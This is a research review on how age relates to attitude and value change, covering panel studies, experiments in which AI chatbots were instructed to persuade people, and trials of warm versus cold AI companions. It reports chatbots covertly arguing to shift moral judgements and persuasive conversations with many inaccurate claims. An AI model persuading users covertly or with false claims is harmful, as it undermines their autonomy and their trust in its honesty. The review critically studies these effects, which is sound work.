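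His method compares how people change after an event with how similar people who did not experience it change over the same years. In an invented example, new parents' support for a policy rises from 0.50 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, while support among similar people without children rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Parenthood then accounts for 0.01 of the rise, and the rest probably reflects something that affected both groups, such as an election.

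Keskintürk estimated the effect of each event on 40 political measures, and the median effect, ignoring direction, was 0.01. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were statistically distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about 12, so some effects are probably real, but only seven were larger than 0.05.

The largest effects mostly followed a first job. Starting work moved views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and lowered trust in other people. The effects were larger for people who started early, mostly before 21. Their trust changed by 0.23 and their views on trade unions by 0.20. People who started late showed no such pattern. This is some of the better evidence that the same event has more effect on the young, although a first job at 17 may also be a different kind of job from one at 27.

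People with little interest in politics also tended to change more. Starting work shifted views on whether foreigners should have the same chances as citizens by 0.13 among the least interested third and by about zero among the most interested third.

These are averages, so they would not show opposite changes that cancel out, for example if parenthood made half of new parents more conservative and half more liberal.

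### Where adolescents differ

None of this work covers people under 16. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, by the Dutch researchers la Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer, fills part of that gap by running the 2021 test on both pupils and adults. The pupils were 12 to 14 when they joined, and the adults came from a national panel of people aged 16 and over. Both groups reported their trust in doctors, judges, politicians, the military and the police between 2018 and 2022. Because the pandemic might have affected the results, the researchers repeated the test without the 2021 survey.

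| Age at the start | Main analysis | Without the 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 (12–13 in the repeat) | Updating for all except judges | Updating for doctors, the military and the police; settled for judges and politicians |
| 16–19 | Updating for the military; settled for the rest | Updating for doctors and the military; settled for judges; unclear for politicians and the police |
| 20 and over | Settled for all five | Settled for all five |

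The contrast between pupils and adults over 20 is clear in both columns, but the age at which trust settles is less clear. In the main analysis, trust seems to have mostly settled by 16 to 19, but that group had only 194 people, and small samples tend to favour the settled-dispositions model. The evidence that the youngest update their trust in politicians, the most political of the five, is also weaker without the pandemic survey.

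For people over 65, the settled dispositions model fitted better than the active updating model, but neither fitted well for trust in doctors, judges or politicians. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have changed what it meant to trust the health system. Whatever the reason, the poor fit makes this weak evidence that older people's trust has settled.

Pupils with little interest in social and political issues mostly showed updating, while the most interested pupils showed more signs of settling, so two 13-year-olds in the same class may differ in how open they are. In *Is trust learned or earned?*, Stals and van Alebeek argue that people learn much of their trust in institutions from other people rather than from how well the institutions perform. A pupil who has no view of the police and asks an AI companion about them might learn some of that trust from its answers.

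Devine and Valgarðsson, in *Stability and Change in Political Trust*, found a similar difference by age in six panels from five countries. Adults' trust fluctuated in the short term but changed little over the long term. In the Netherlands, on a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers differed by an average of 0.11 after 13 months and 0.15 after 12 years. If independent changes had accumulated, the average difference would have grown with the square root of time, to about 0.37. In Switzerland, 58% of people were within one point of their original answer on a scale from 0 to 10 after 19 years.

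The exceptions were people who joined a panel when young. In the Swiss data, those under 25 at the start changed more than older people, and those under 16 changed most. In an American panel first interviewed at 18 or 19, people changed much more between then and their mid-thirties than between their mid-thirties and 50. But the first period ran from 1965 to 1982, when trust in government was falling across the United States. The youngest people in the Swiss data may also have answered more carelessly. This is less of a problem in the Dutch comparison because it measures whether changes last.

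Devine and Valgarðsson also studied how adults' trust changed with their circumstances. Losing a job lowered trust by about 5% in Britain, and getting a university degree raised it by less than 2%. When a Dutch voter's party left the government, the voter's trust in politicians fell by about one point out of ten, but the gap between the winning and losing sides closed within about a year, as the settled-dispositions model predicts. The job-loss figure is an average over adults of all ages, so we can't tell from it whether unemployment has a deeper effect at 20 than at 50.

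If so many views have settled by 18, they must form earlier, and researchers know little about how. Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey (2026), in *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood*, surveyed 228 children aged 10 to 12 in North Carolina, using questions written for adults. More than half the children gave an opinion on every issue, even though they could answer "don't know". The average correlation between items was 0.24 for the children and 0.47 for their parents. On most issues the children's opinions were only weakly related to their parents', so they were not simply repeating what they heard at home.

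The families were more educated than average, so the children were probably more opinionated than most. The researchers surveyed them only once, so nobody knows how many of these opinions will last. But an AI companion that talks politics with an 11-year-old would often be talking to a child who already has political views.

### Why stable adults may still be open to change

All these panels measure how much people change in the lives they happen to lead. Suppose 1% of adults permanently change their view on some question within two years. Perhaps only 10% of adults met a serious and sustained challenge to their view, and one in ten of those changed it. Or perhaps every adult met such a challenge, and one in a hundred changed. The panel result would be 1% in both cases. But if a companion then gave every adult a challenge of that kind, 10% would change in the first case and 1% in the second.

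Edelmann and colleagues accept that they can't tell these cases apart. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* likewise warns that an attitude that looks settled over four years could still change lastingly if circumstances changed. Gay rights are the best example. Adults of all ages lived through the same public argument, and more of them than usual changed their minds for good, while most of their other views didn't change.

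Adults already experience sustained influence from other people, and it seems to change them little. Marriage brings years of daily conversation with one person, and a new job brings daily contact with new colleagues, yet Keskintürk found that, apart from a first job, neither changes political views much on average. But people tend to marry someone who already agrees with them, and spouses don't all push in the same direction. A widely used companion with a consistent leaning would be a different kind of influence. One that mostly agreed with its users would be more like a spouse who shares their views, and might keep those views as they are.

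Panel studies could also miss even a large effect from a companion. Like rank-order stability, φ does not reflect a shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant α absorbs it. A continuous influence causes a further problem, because the settled-dispositions model assumes that temporary influences cancel out over time. Imagine a woman whose own baseline is 4 but whose companion keeps her at 6. If she joins a panel after she starts using it, she will answer 6 in every survey, and researchers will conclude that she has a settled disposition at 6. They would discover the companion's effect only if she stopped using it and her answers fell back to 4.

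## Since 2023: how far conversations with AI change minds, and at which ages

Experiments can detect effects that panel studies would miss, because researchers randomly assign who talks to the AI and which view it argues for. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation is the cause. Most of these experiments have tested a single conversation, usually about politics.

### Nine minutes on a political issue

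*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. In these, 76,977 adults rated their agreement with statements on one of 707 political issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. Afterwards they rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

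Talking to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions by about 9 points compared with the control group. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved them 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Talking to a later version of GPT-4o had the largest effect, at almost 12 points.

Participants' views moved most when the researchers told the model to supply facts and evidence (10.6 points, against 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible). Tailoring the conversation to details about the participant, in some cases including age, added only 0.4 points on average. Telling a model that a participant is 20 apparently makes it little more persuasive, though 20-year-olds may still be easier to persuade.

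Combining the most effective models, instructions and training methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times as much computation adds 1.6 points and found that changes in later training can add more, so current models are probably more persuasive.

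One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A 9-point shift would have shrunk to about 3.5 points, which is still a lot for a nine-minute text conversation.

The paper's main text does not give the effects by age, although the researchers collected participants' ages and had enough participants to detect quite small differences between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds. The replication materials are public, so someone else could still make the comparison.

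### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. The table shows the difference in final ratings between participants whose model argued for one candidate and those whose model argued for the other.

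| Election | People | Gap between the groups | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | – |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These gaps are between people pushed in opposite directions, so each AI moved its own group by only about half the gap. The American effect was small, probably because voters had already made up their minds about Donald Trump. A statistical model based mainly on people's earlier answers accounted for 94% of the variation in their later answers in the United States, and about 79% in Canada and Poland.

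Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them resist more or shown them which answer the researchers wanted. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign.

Roughly a third of the effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* remained more than a month later. I would not rely heavily on that figure. Lin and colleagues measured how much each participant in the American experiment changed during the conversation, then estimated what share of that change remained at the follow-up, adjusting for the first answer. They tested this method on simulated data in which the AI caused every change, but real people also change their answers by accident. Suppose a woman's usual answer is 50, but she carelessly marks 60 before the conversation, then 50 just after it and again a month later. The data would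 show a lasting 10-point change even though she never changed her mind.

The equation has the same form as Kiley and Vaisey's, which gives nearly half the weight to the more recent answer even if people's answers only vary around a fixed view. A result of one-third is therefore possible even if the AI had no lasting effect. The British follow-up avoids this problem because it compares group averages, in which random changes cancel out.

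Lin and colleagues also tested how far a change of opinion spreads. Before a 2024 Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, an AI argued for or against the measure with 193 people who had no extreme view on it. The table shows how far apart the two groups were afterwards on related questions, each rated from 0 to 100.

| Question | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| The ballot measure itself | 22.7 |
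| Legalising psychedelics | 16.1 |
| Legalising drugs in general | 8.9 |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | 5.3 |
| Legalising cannabis | 2.6 (could be chance) |
| Whether states or the federal government should decide | 0.0 |

The effect shrinks quickly the less related the questions are to what people had discussed. If the conversation had made people value personal freedom more, their views on cannabis should have shifted too, though many may already have had firmer opinions about cannabis.

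Similarly, in the American election experiment, the conversations shifted people's preference between the candidates but not how warmly they felt towards Democrats or Republicans. Feelings about a party are closer than candidate preference to the loyalties studied in the older research on age. In Canada, though, the conversations did shift warmth towards the parties, by 2 to 4 points.

### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

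Most companion users talk to a system that nobody has told to persuade them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, they moved 3.5 points towards the model's position, but this shift came entirely from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those conversations shifted attitudes by more than 10 points compared with ordinary ones. Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Daily conversations with a companion could still add up to an effect, even if the shift in each one is too small to detect.

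An AI model that tries to persuade people is about as effective as a human persuader. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two (g = 0.02, where 0.2 would count as small). Results varied widely between studies, and they did not compare results by age. Still, if AI and human persuasion work similarly, Visser and Krosnick's telephone experiments offer a reasonable first guess about which adults an AI would persuade most easily.

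Companions often have a face, a voice and a personality, which most of these experiments leave out. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about the environment with a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson, an unnamed woman or a plain text chatbot, or to have no conversation. In a shopping task right afterwards, people who had talked to any of the four speaking characters chose more sustainable products than people who had no conversation. The difference was almost the same when they were compared with people who had used the text chatbot, so the text chatbot seems to have had very little effect.

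Only 287 people returned two months later, and the design included another session in between. The whale was the only character whose group still clearly differed from people who had no conversation, and the difference was in product choice. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because many people had dropped out and the whale had not done significantly better than the other characters. Still, it suggests that text-only experiments may underestimate how much a companion with a voice could influence people.

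### Moral judgements after two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to measure something closer to values than party preferences or shopping choices. They tested 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 22.8. Each person rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

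After first rating each act, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for instance by mentioning the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, and if it was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four acts, the chatbot chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

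| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The same people appear in more than one row. The second row includes only 26 people because the others had not rated any of the discussed acts low enough. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and moved slightly further over the next two weeks, while the control ratings hardly changed.

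### Regression to the mean

The chatbot always argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, but ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 90 people all think, on balance, that the teacher with the ruler deserves a 5, but their answers vary at random. In the first survey, 30 say 3, 30 say 5 and 30 say 7. In the second, each of these groups again splits evenly between 3, 5 and 7, so each averages 5. The people who first said 7 have dropped by an average of 2 points and those who first said 3 have risen by 2, although nobody has changed their mind.

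The average of all 90 people is 5 both times. A control group that combines high and low ratings will therefore look stable, even when its high ratings are falling and its low ratings are rising. The control row in the table combines them this way, and its average starts near the middle of the scale.

In reality people do differ in their views, so ratings move only part of the way back. If the spread of ratings stays the same, the expected later rating is:

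- later average + correlation × (first rating − first average)

If ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.75, and the acts people discussed had the same underlying averages as the control acts, the formula gives 5.38 + 0.75 × (7.48 − 5.58) = 6.81 for the high ratings, which matches what Teng and colleagues found. For the low ratings it gives 5.38 + 0.75 × (3.19 − 5.58) = 3.59, far below the actual 4.67. The correlation is a guess, but a reasonable one, since personal values correlate at about 0.75 over six weeks. Regression to the mean could therefore explain all of the lasting move towards leniency, but probably not all of the move towards strictness.

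Teng and colleagues checked for this problem in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Just after the conversations, the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved, but neither set of control ratings had moved noticeably. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045), where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the chatbot had no effect. The immediate shift therefore looks real. There is little regression to the mean over five minutes, presumably because people remember the answers they have just given.

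The check on the two-week result is much less convincing. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups was narrowing. To show a lasting effect, they would need to compare the change from first rating to last with the same change in control ratings that started equally high, and the supplement does not report that test. The low control ratings also drifted upwards, though there were too few of them to conclude much.

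Their main test combines both directions into a single index, and it has a similar flaw. For acts that people discussed, a change counts as positive if it follows the chatbot's argument. For control acts, any rise counts as positive and any fall as negative. Suppose one rating falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 3 to 4, both in the direction the chatbot argued. As discussed acts, they score 1/8 and 1/3, an average of 0.23. As control acts, they score −1/8 and 1/3, an average of 0.10. The index would show persuasion even though the ratings had changed in the same way. After two weeks, the actual averages were 0.158 for discussed acts and 0.030 for control acts (p = 0.043), and at least some of that gap probably comes from how the index scores changes.

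Even if the shifts last, calling them changes in values would be an overstatement. A rating of one manager's favouritism is an attitude towards a particular act. The chatbot also made many participants more lenient about some acts and stricter about others, which could happen without changing how much they care about fairness. Their views on how severely to punish the people involved changed only slightly, and on the combined index that effect had disappeared after two weeks.

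Teng and colleagues also report that participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. They conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but that doesn't follow, since people can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it.

The experiment can't show whether 20-year-olds are unusually easy to influence, because nearly everyone in it was about that age. Age made no difference to how much the punishment ratings changed, but the age range was too narrow to expect one.

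### Young and old adults

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Everyone judged two moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their view, read the argument aloud, and rated the act again.

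| Reversed their judgement | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

Across both dilemmas, the age difference in reversals was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.08), but the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. On the switch dilemma, 29 of 74 older people reversed, compared with 13 of 56 students, so the odds of reversing were about 2.1 times as high for the older group. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.5 or more, so it could easily miss a doubling of the odds, which would matter a great deal in practice.

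Tamura and colleagues also measured how many points people moved, whether or not they crossed the middle of the scale. Older people moved significantly further overall (p = 0.03), but the difference came from the switch dilemma. On the footbridge dilemma, the two groups moved about equally.

Older participants were more confident in their first answers than the students were, but changed those answers at least as often. Visser and Krosnick had found hints of the same mismatch between confidence and resistance to change.

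The biggest weakness is that nobody rated the dilemmas twice without seeing a counterargument. A person who answered 3 and then 4 counted as having reversed, even if the second answer was a slip. If older people answer less consistently, as Krosnick and Alwin found in political surveys, some of their extra reversals could be noise. Others could be due to politeness, since an experimenter was in the room and had just reminded participants of their first answer.

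Experience with AI is another possible explanation. Before the study, 84% of the students had used a language model, but only 12% of the older people had. Some older participants may have been impressed by the model because they had never seen one in use. Past use did not predict who reversed, but the analysis could not test this well, because only nine older people had used a language model and only nine students had not. A comparison in 2035, when most 75-year-olds will have used chatbots for a decade, might give a different result.

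Mental ability seems to matter in some cases. On the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed their judgment had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. There was no such pattern on the switch dilemma or among the students. The older group's average IQ was high, at about 116, so the study may understate the effect in older people generally.

In Poland the age pattern was reversed, with the AI having smaller effects on older participants. Lin and colleagues found this using a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides participants into groups to find out whose views an intervention affects most. Age was the most important of 18 characteristics. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and when they applied the same method to the Canadian data, trust in AI was the most important characteristic.

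The Polish and Japanese results may both be right. Dinas's research on Watergate left open the possibility that older people resist changing their minds mainly on subjects they know well. If so, they should be harder to persuade about an election than about a trolley dilemma. The two studies also group ages differently, and Tamura and colleagues had no middle-aged participants, so their results can't test the life-stages model.

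*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that age had no significant effect on whether people chose adverts written by AI or by humans (p = 0.363), but it had a large effect on how well they could tell which adverts came from AI. Choosing the better of two adverts is very different from changing your mind, so this tells us little about susceptibility.

### Trust, familiarity and uncertainty

If AI persuades people more easily when they trust it, age groups that differ in trust could also differ in how much it persuades them. The evidence that trust matters is mixed. Trust was the most important characteristic in the Canadian experiment, where people who trusted AI more also changed their views more. In Japan, trust in AI did not predict who reversed their judgement, and the young and old groups trusted it about equally.

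Familiarity seems to matter less. Aldahoul and colleagues found that experience with language models, following the news and interest in politics made no difference to how much Americans changed their views. But people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party.

Whether people change a judgement may depend more on how sure they are of it than on what they think of AI. Tamura and colleagues found that people who considered a dilemma difficult were more likely to change their answer. On the switch dilemma, people who had doubted their first answer were also more likely to change it. This fits what Reiter and colleagues found in adolescents and young adults. A companion would then have most influence on questions its user has not yet settled. A 15-year-old probably has more of those than a 50-year-old, though someone newly widowed at 75 may also have quite a few.

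### No comparable experiment on minors

There appears to be no published randomised experiment on whether talking with an AI chatbot changes the attitudes or values of people under 18, though a small or recent one could have gone unnoticed. Such an experiment would be hard to run, because the usual online panels recruit adults and few parents or ethics committees would welcome an attempt to change a 13-year-old's moral views.

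Adolescents are probably easier to influence than adults on subjects they care about, but nobody has measured how much easier when the influence comes from an AI. The nearest substitute is the London museum experiment on risk ratings, in which 12- to 14-year-olds moved about four times as far as adults over 25 towards another person's rating. Simply multiplying the AI results by four would be a mistake, because it would turn a 9-point shift in British adults into one of more than 35 points after nine minutes of conversation. Many 13-year-olds would also lose interest in a long argument full of facts about housing policy, the kind that worked best on adults.

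### From one conversation to lasting values

These experiments measure susceptibility well but say much less about persistence, partly because of when researchers stop looking.

About 40% of the 9-point shift in Britain, or about 3.6 points, remained after a month. If people keep losing 60% of what is left each month, the shift falls to 1.4 points after two months and less than 0.1 after six. Or it might fade quickly at first and then level off, leaving about 3.6 points for years. Both patterns are consistent with a single follow-up. The difference matters for anyone worried about a 20-year-old's values at 30, and a second follow-up after a year would help considerably in telling which pattern is right.

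Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than a single one. If the effect keeps fading by 60% a month, but the person has another equally effective conversation every month, the effect just after each conversation rises towards a limit of 9 + 3.6 + 1.44 + … = 15 points. If the conversations end, the effect is almost gone within six months. This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because people who use AI companions talk to them far more than once a month, and later conversations probably add less.

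Age could make a large difference to how much of the change lasts, but none of these studies tested whether a 20-year-old keeps more of it than a 60-year-old. The age patterns from Poland and Japan cover only the first few minutes. Lin and colleagues checked whether the effect lasted longer in people who followed the news or remembered something of the conversation, and found no clear sign that it did.

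The experiments also did not ask people to rank their values before and after. The Massachusetts results suggest that an argument about one policy has little effect on views about other subjects, so changing someone's values may take many conversations that argue in the same direction on different subjects. Or it may take a conversation about the value itself, like the attack on equality in the experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe. Researchers could repeat that experiment with a chatbot in several age groups and follow the participants for a year.

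## AI companions since 2017: who uses them and what weeks of use do

In most persuasion experiments, people talked for a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot that argued for a position. People who use AI companions return to the same system for months, usually to talk about their own lives.

Replika, the first modern companion app to become popular, launched in 2017. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, report that Replika's user base grew by 35% during the Covid pandemic, and that users of such apps describe having friendships, mentorships and romances with them. Character.AI, where people talk to invented or famous characters, and Snapchat's My AI came later. By 2025 these services together had hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent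 impacts of human-AI relationships*.

General chatbots have since taken over much of this role. In a 2025 survey of 2,028 British adults by Kirk and colleagues, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Of these users, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT and only 5% an app designed for companionship. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit community whose members mostly began using AI for emotional support by accident, while using chatbots for something else.

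### Who uses AI for company

The table separates use of any chatbot from use for support or company. The figures for children come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), those for teenagers from Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), and those for American adults from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The British figures come from Kirk and colleagues.

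| Group | Kind of use | Ever | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 9–12 | Any chatbot or companion | Nearly half | – | – |
| US, 13–17 | Any chatbot | 64% | – | About 30% |
| US, 13–17 | Casual conversation | 16% | – | – |
| US, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% | – | – |
| US, 18–29 | Emotional support | About 20% | – | – |
| US, all adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | – | – |
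| US, all adults | Companionship | 4% | – | – |
| UK, all adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% (past year) | 8% | 4% |

On these figures, young adults are the most likely to use AI for emotional support. If people under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, the share among those aged 30 and over is (10 − 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 7.5%. The share is probably lower still among people over 65, since only 20% of them use chatbots to search for information, compared with 54% of those under 30. The teenage survey took place about five months before the adult one, which could explain a little of the difference between 12% of teenagers and 20% of young adults.

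In Britain, the odds of having used AI for company fell by about 2% with each year of age, after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for how often people used AI in general. At that rate, a 70-year-old's odds would be 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 times a 20-year-old's. If half of 20-year-olds had used AI for company, about 27% of otherwise similar 70-year-olds would have.

More than a third of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, and Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports that nearly three-quarters have used a chatbot by age 13. These ages are among those at which children yielded most in the experiments on social influence. But the figures include every kind of use, so a child who once asked for help with fractions counts the same as one who confides in a chatbot every night. The daily figure for teenagers also includes homework.

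Broad definitions of "companion" explain most of the alarming headlines. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. Their definition includes general chatbots when young people use them to share feelings, role-play or talk about their day. Pew Research Center found that 12% of the same age group had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives a figure of four out of five teenagers for the two uses combined, so we can learn almost nothing from it about emotional support alone. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 33% of more than 16,000 young people around the world said they had an AI companion, which could mean anything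 from a daily confidant to an occasional homework helper.

### Young adolescents and friendly chatbots

Kim and colleagues tested whether the way a chatbot talks affects how close young people feel to it. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short transcripts of a chatbot talking with a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational style, the chatbot told the student that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the transparent style, it was supportive but said that AI has no feelings, and it talked about what students in general go through. The adolescents rated both on five-point scales.

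| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style made the chatbot seem closer and more trustworthy but about equally helpful. The averages don't fit that conclusion very well, because helpfulness differed more (0.41) than trust did (0.31). The student's lines also differ between the transcripts, with the student ending up worried about seeming annoying in the transparent version but thanking the chatbot in the relational one. Some readers may have preferred the conversation that seemed to go better. Reading a transcript is also very different from confiding in a chatbot.

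Adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. If this preference carries over to daily use, the young people most drawn to a companion may also have the fewest other people to balance its influence.

Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent style, but they were choosing for their child, so the result doesn't show that adults themselves are less drawn to friendly chatbots. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which younger adolescents, especially those under 15, were more likely than older ones to see chatbots as human-like, and sometimes described them as friends much like their human ones. One proposed reason is that younger adolescents know less about how AI works.

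Knowing that a companion is artificial may do little to prevent attachment, though. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by teenagers. Some writers described guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards a companion they knew was not a person. Others used companions to explore who they were or to rehearse difficult conversations. The researchers searched specifically for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

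### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran the most thorough trial so far of how an AI companion's manner affects people over time. They recruited 2,028 adults in Britain and randomly varied the manner of an AI model, which participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those recruited, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last day.

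The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship. Inside a language model, long lists of numbers represent the text so far. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, called a steering vector, which makes the replies warmer when added to those numbers and colder when subtracted:

- steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The researchers steered the model at five strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) and assigned about 400 people to each. At 0 the model behaved as usual. At the positive settings it joked, expressed emotion, showed interest in the user and described experiences of its own. At the negative settings it was formal and impersonal. They chose steering over written instructions, which would have been easier, because a user can undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. In simulated tests, such requests changed the style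 of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and hardly affected steered ones.

Half the participants discussed personal matters and the other half British government policy. Separately, half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. The table shows how many points higher people with the two warm settings scored than people with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

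| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

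As in the election experiments, the gap between two opposite versions probably overstates the effect of a warm model compared with an ordinary one. Attachment peaked at a warmth of about 0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a natural warmth equivalent to 0.28, not far below that peak.

The warm models became less appealing with time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the month went on. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

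Kirk and colleagues call this wanting something more while liking it less, and 23% of participants showed the pattern. I don't think this means 23% became dependent, because the classification counts any upward trend in sadness and any downward trend in liking, however slight, and the approaching end of the study raised sadness for many people. Comparing the groups is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one.

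A month of warm conversation did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

### A change in a general belief

After a month, participants with warm models scored 4.93 points higher on belief that AI is conscious than those with cold ones, although nobody had set out to convince them of it. The questions were about AI assistants in general and covered emotions, self-awareness and the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. This result is the closest any trial has come to showing that daily use of a companion can change a general belief.

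A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. When researchers questioned them a month later, the difference was 0.88 points, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief changes only with repeated conversations. That is plausible, but the daily users answered just after their last conversation, while the others had gone a month without one, so a single conversation might have had an effect that faded. The researchers also had not assigned people to the two studies at random. Questioning some daily users again after a month's break would make the comparison fairer and show whether the change lasts.

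Belief about whether AI has feelings is also unusual, because a chatbot that talks about its feelings gives its user something like testimony on that question, twenty times, but none on whether tradition matters more than independence. A belief about AI is also not a value, although it might eventually affect whom a person thinks deserves concern.

The paper's main text uses age only as a control variable, so it doesn't show whether 20-year-olds became more attached or changed their beliefs more than 60-year-olds. That comparison would be worth making because, if older people resist change mainly on subjects they know well, they should have changed their beliefs about as much as young people did on a question this new.

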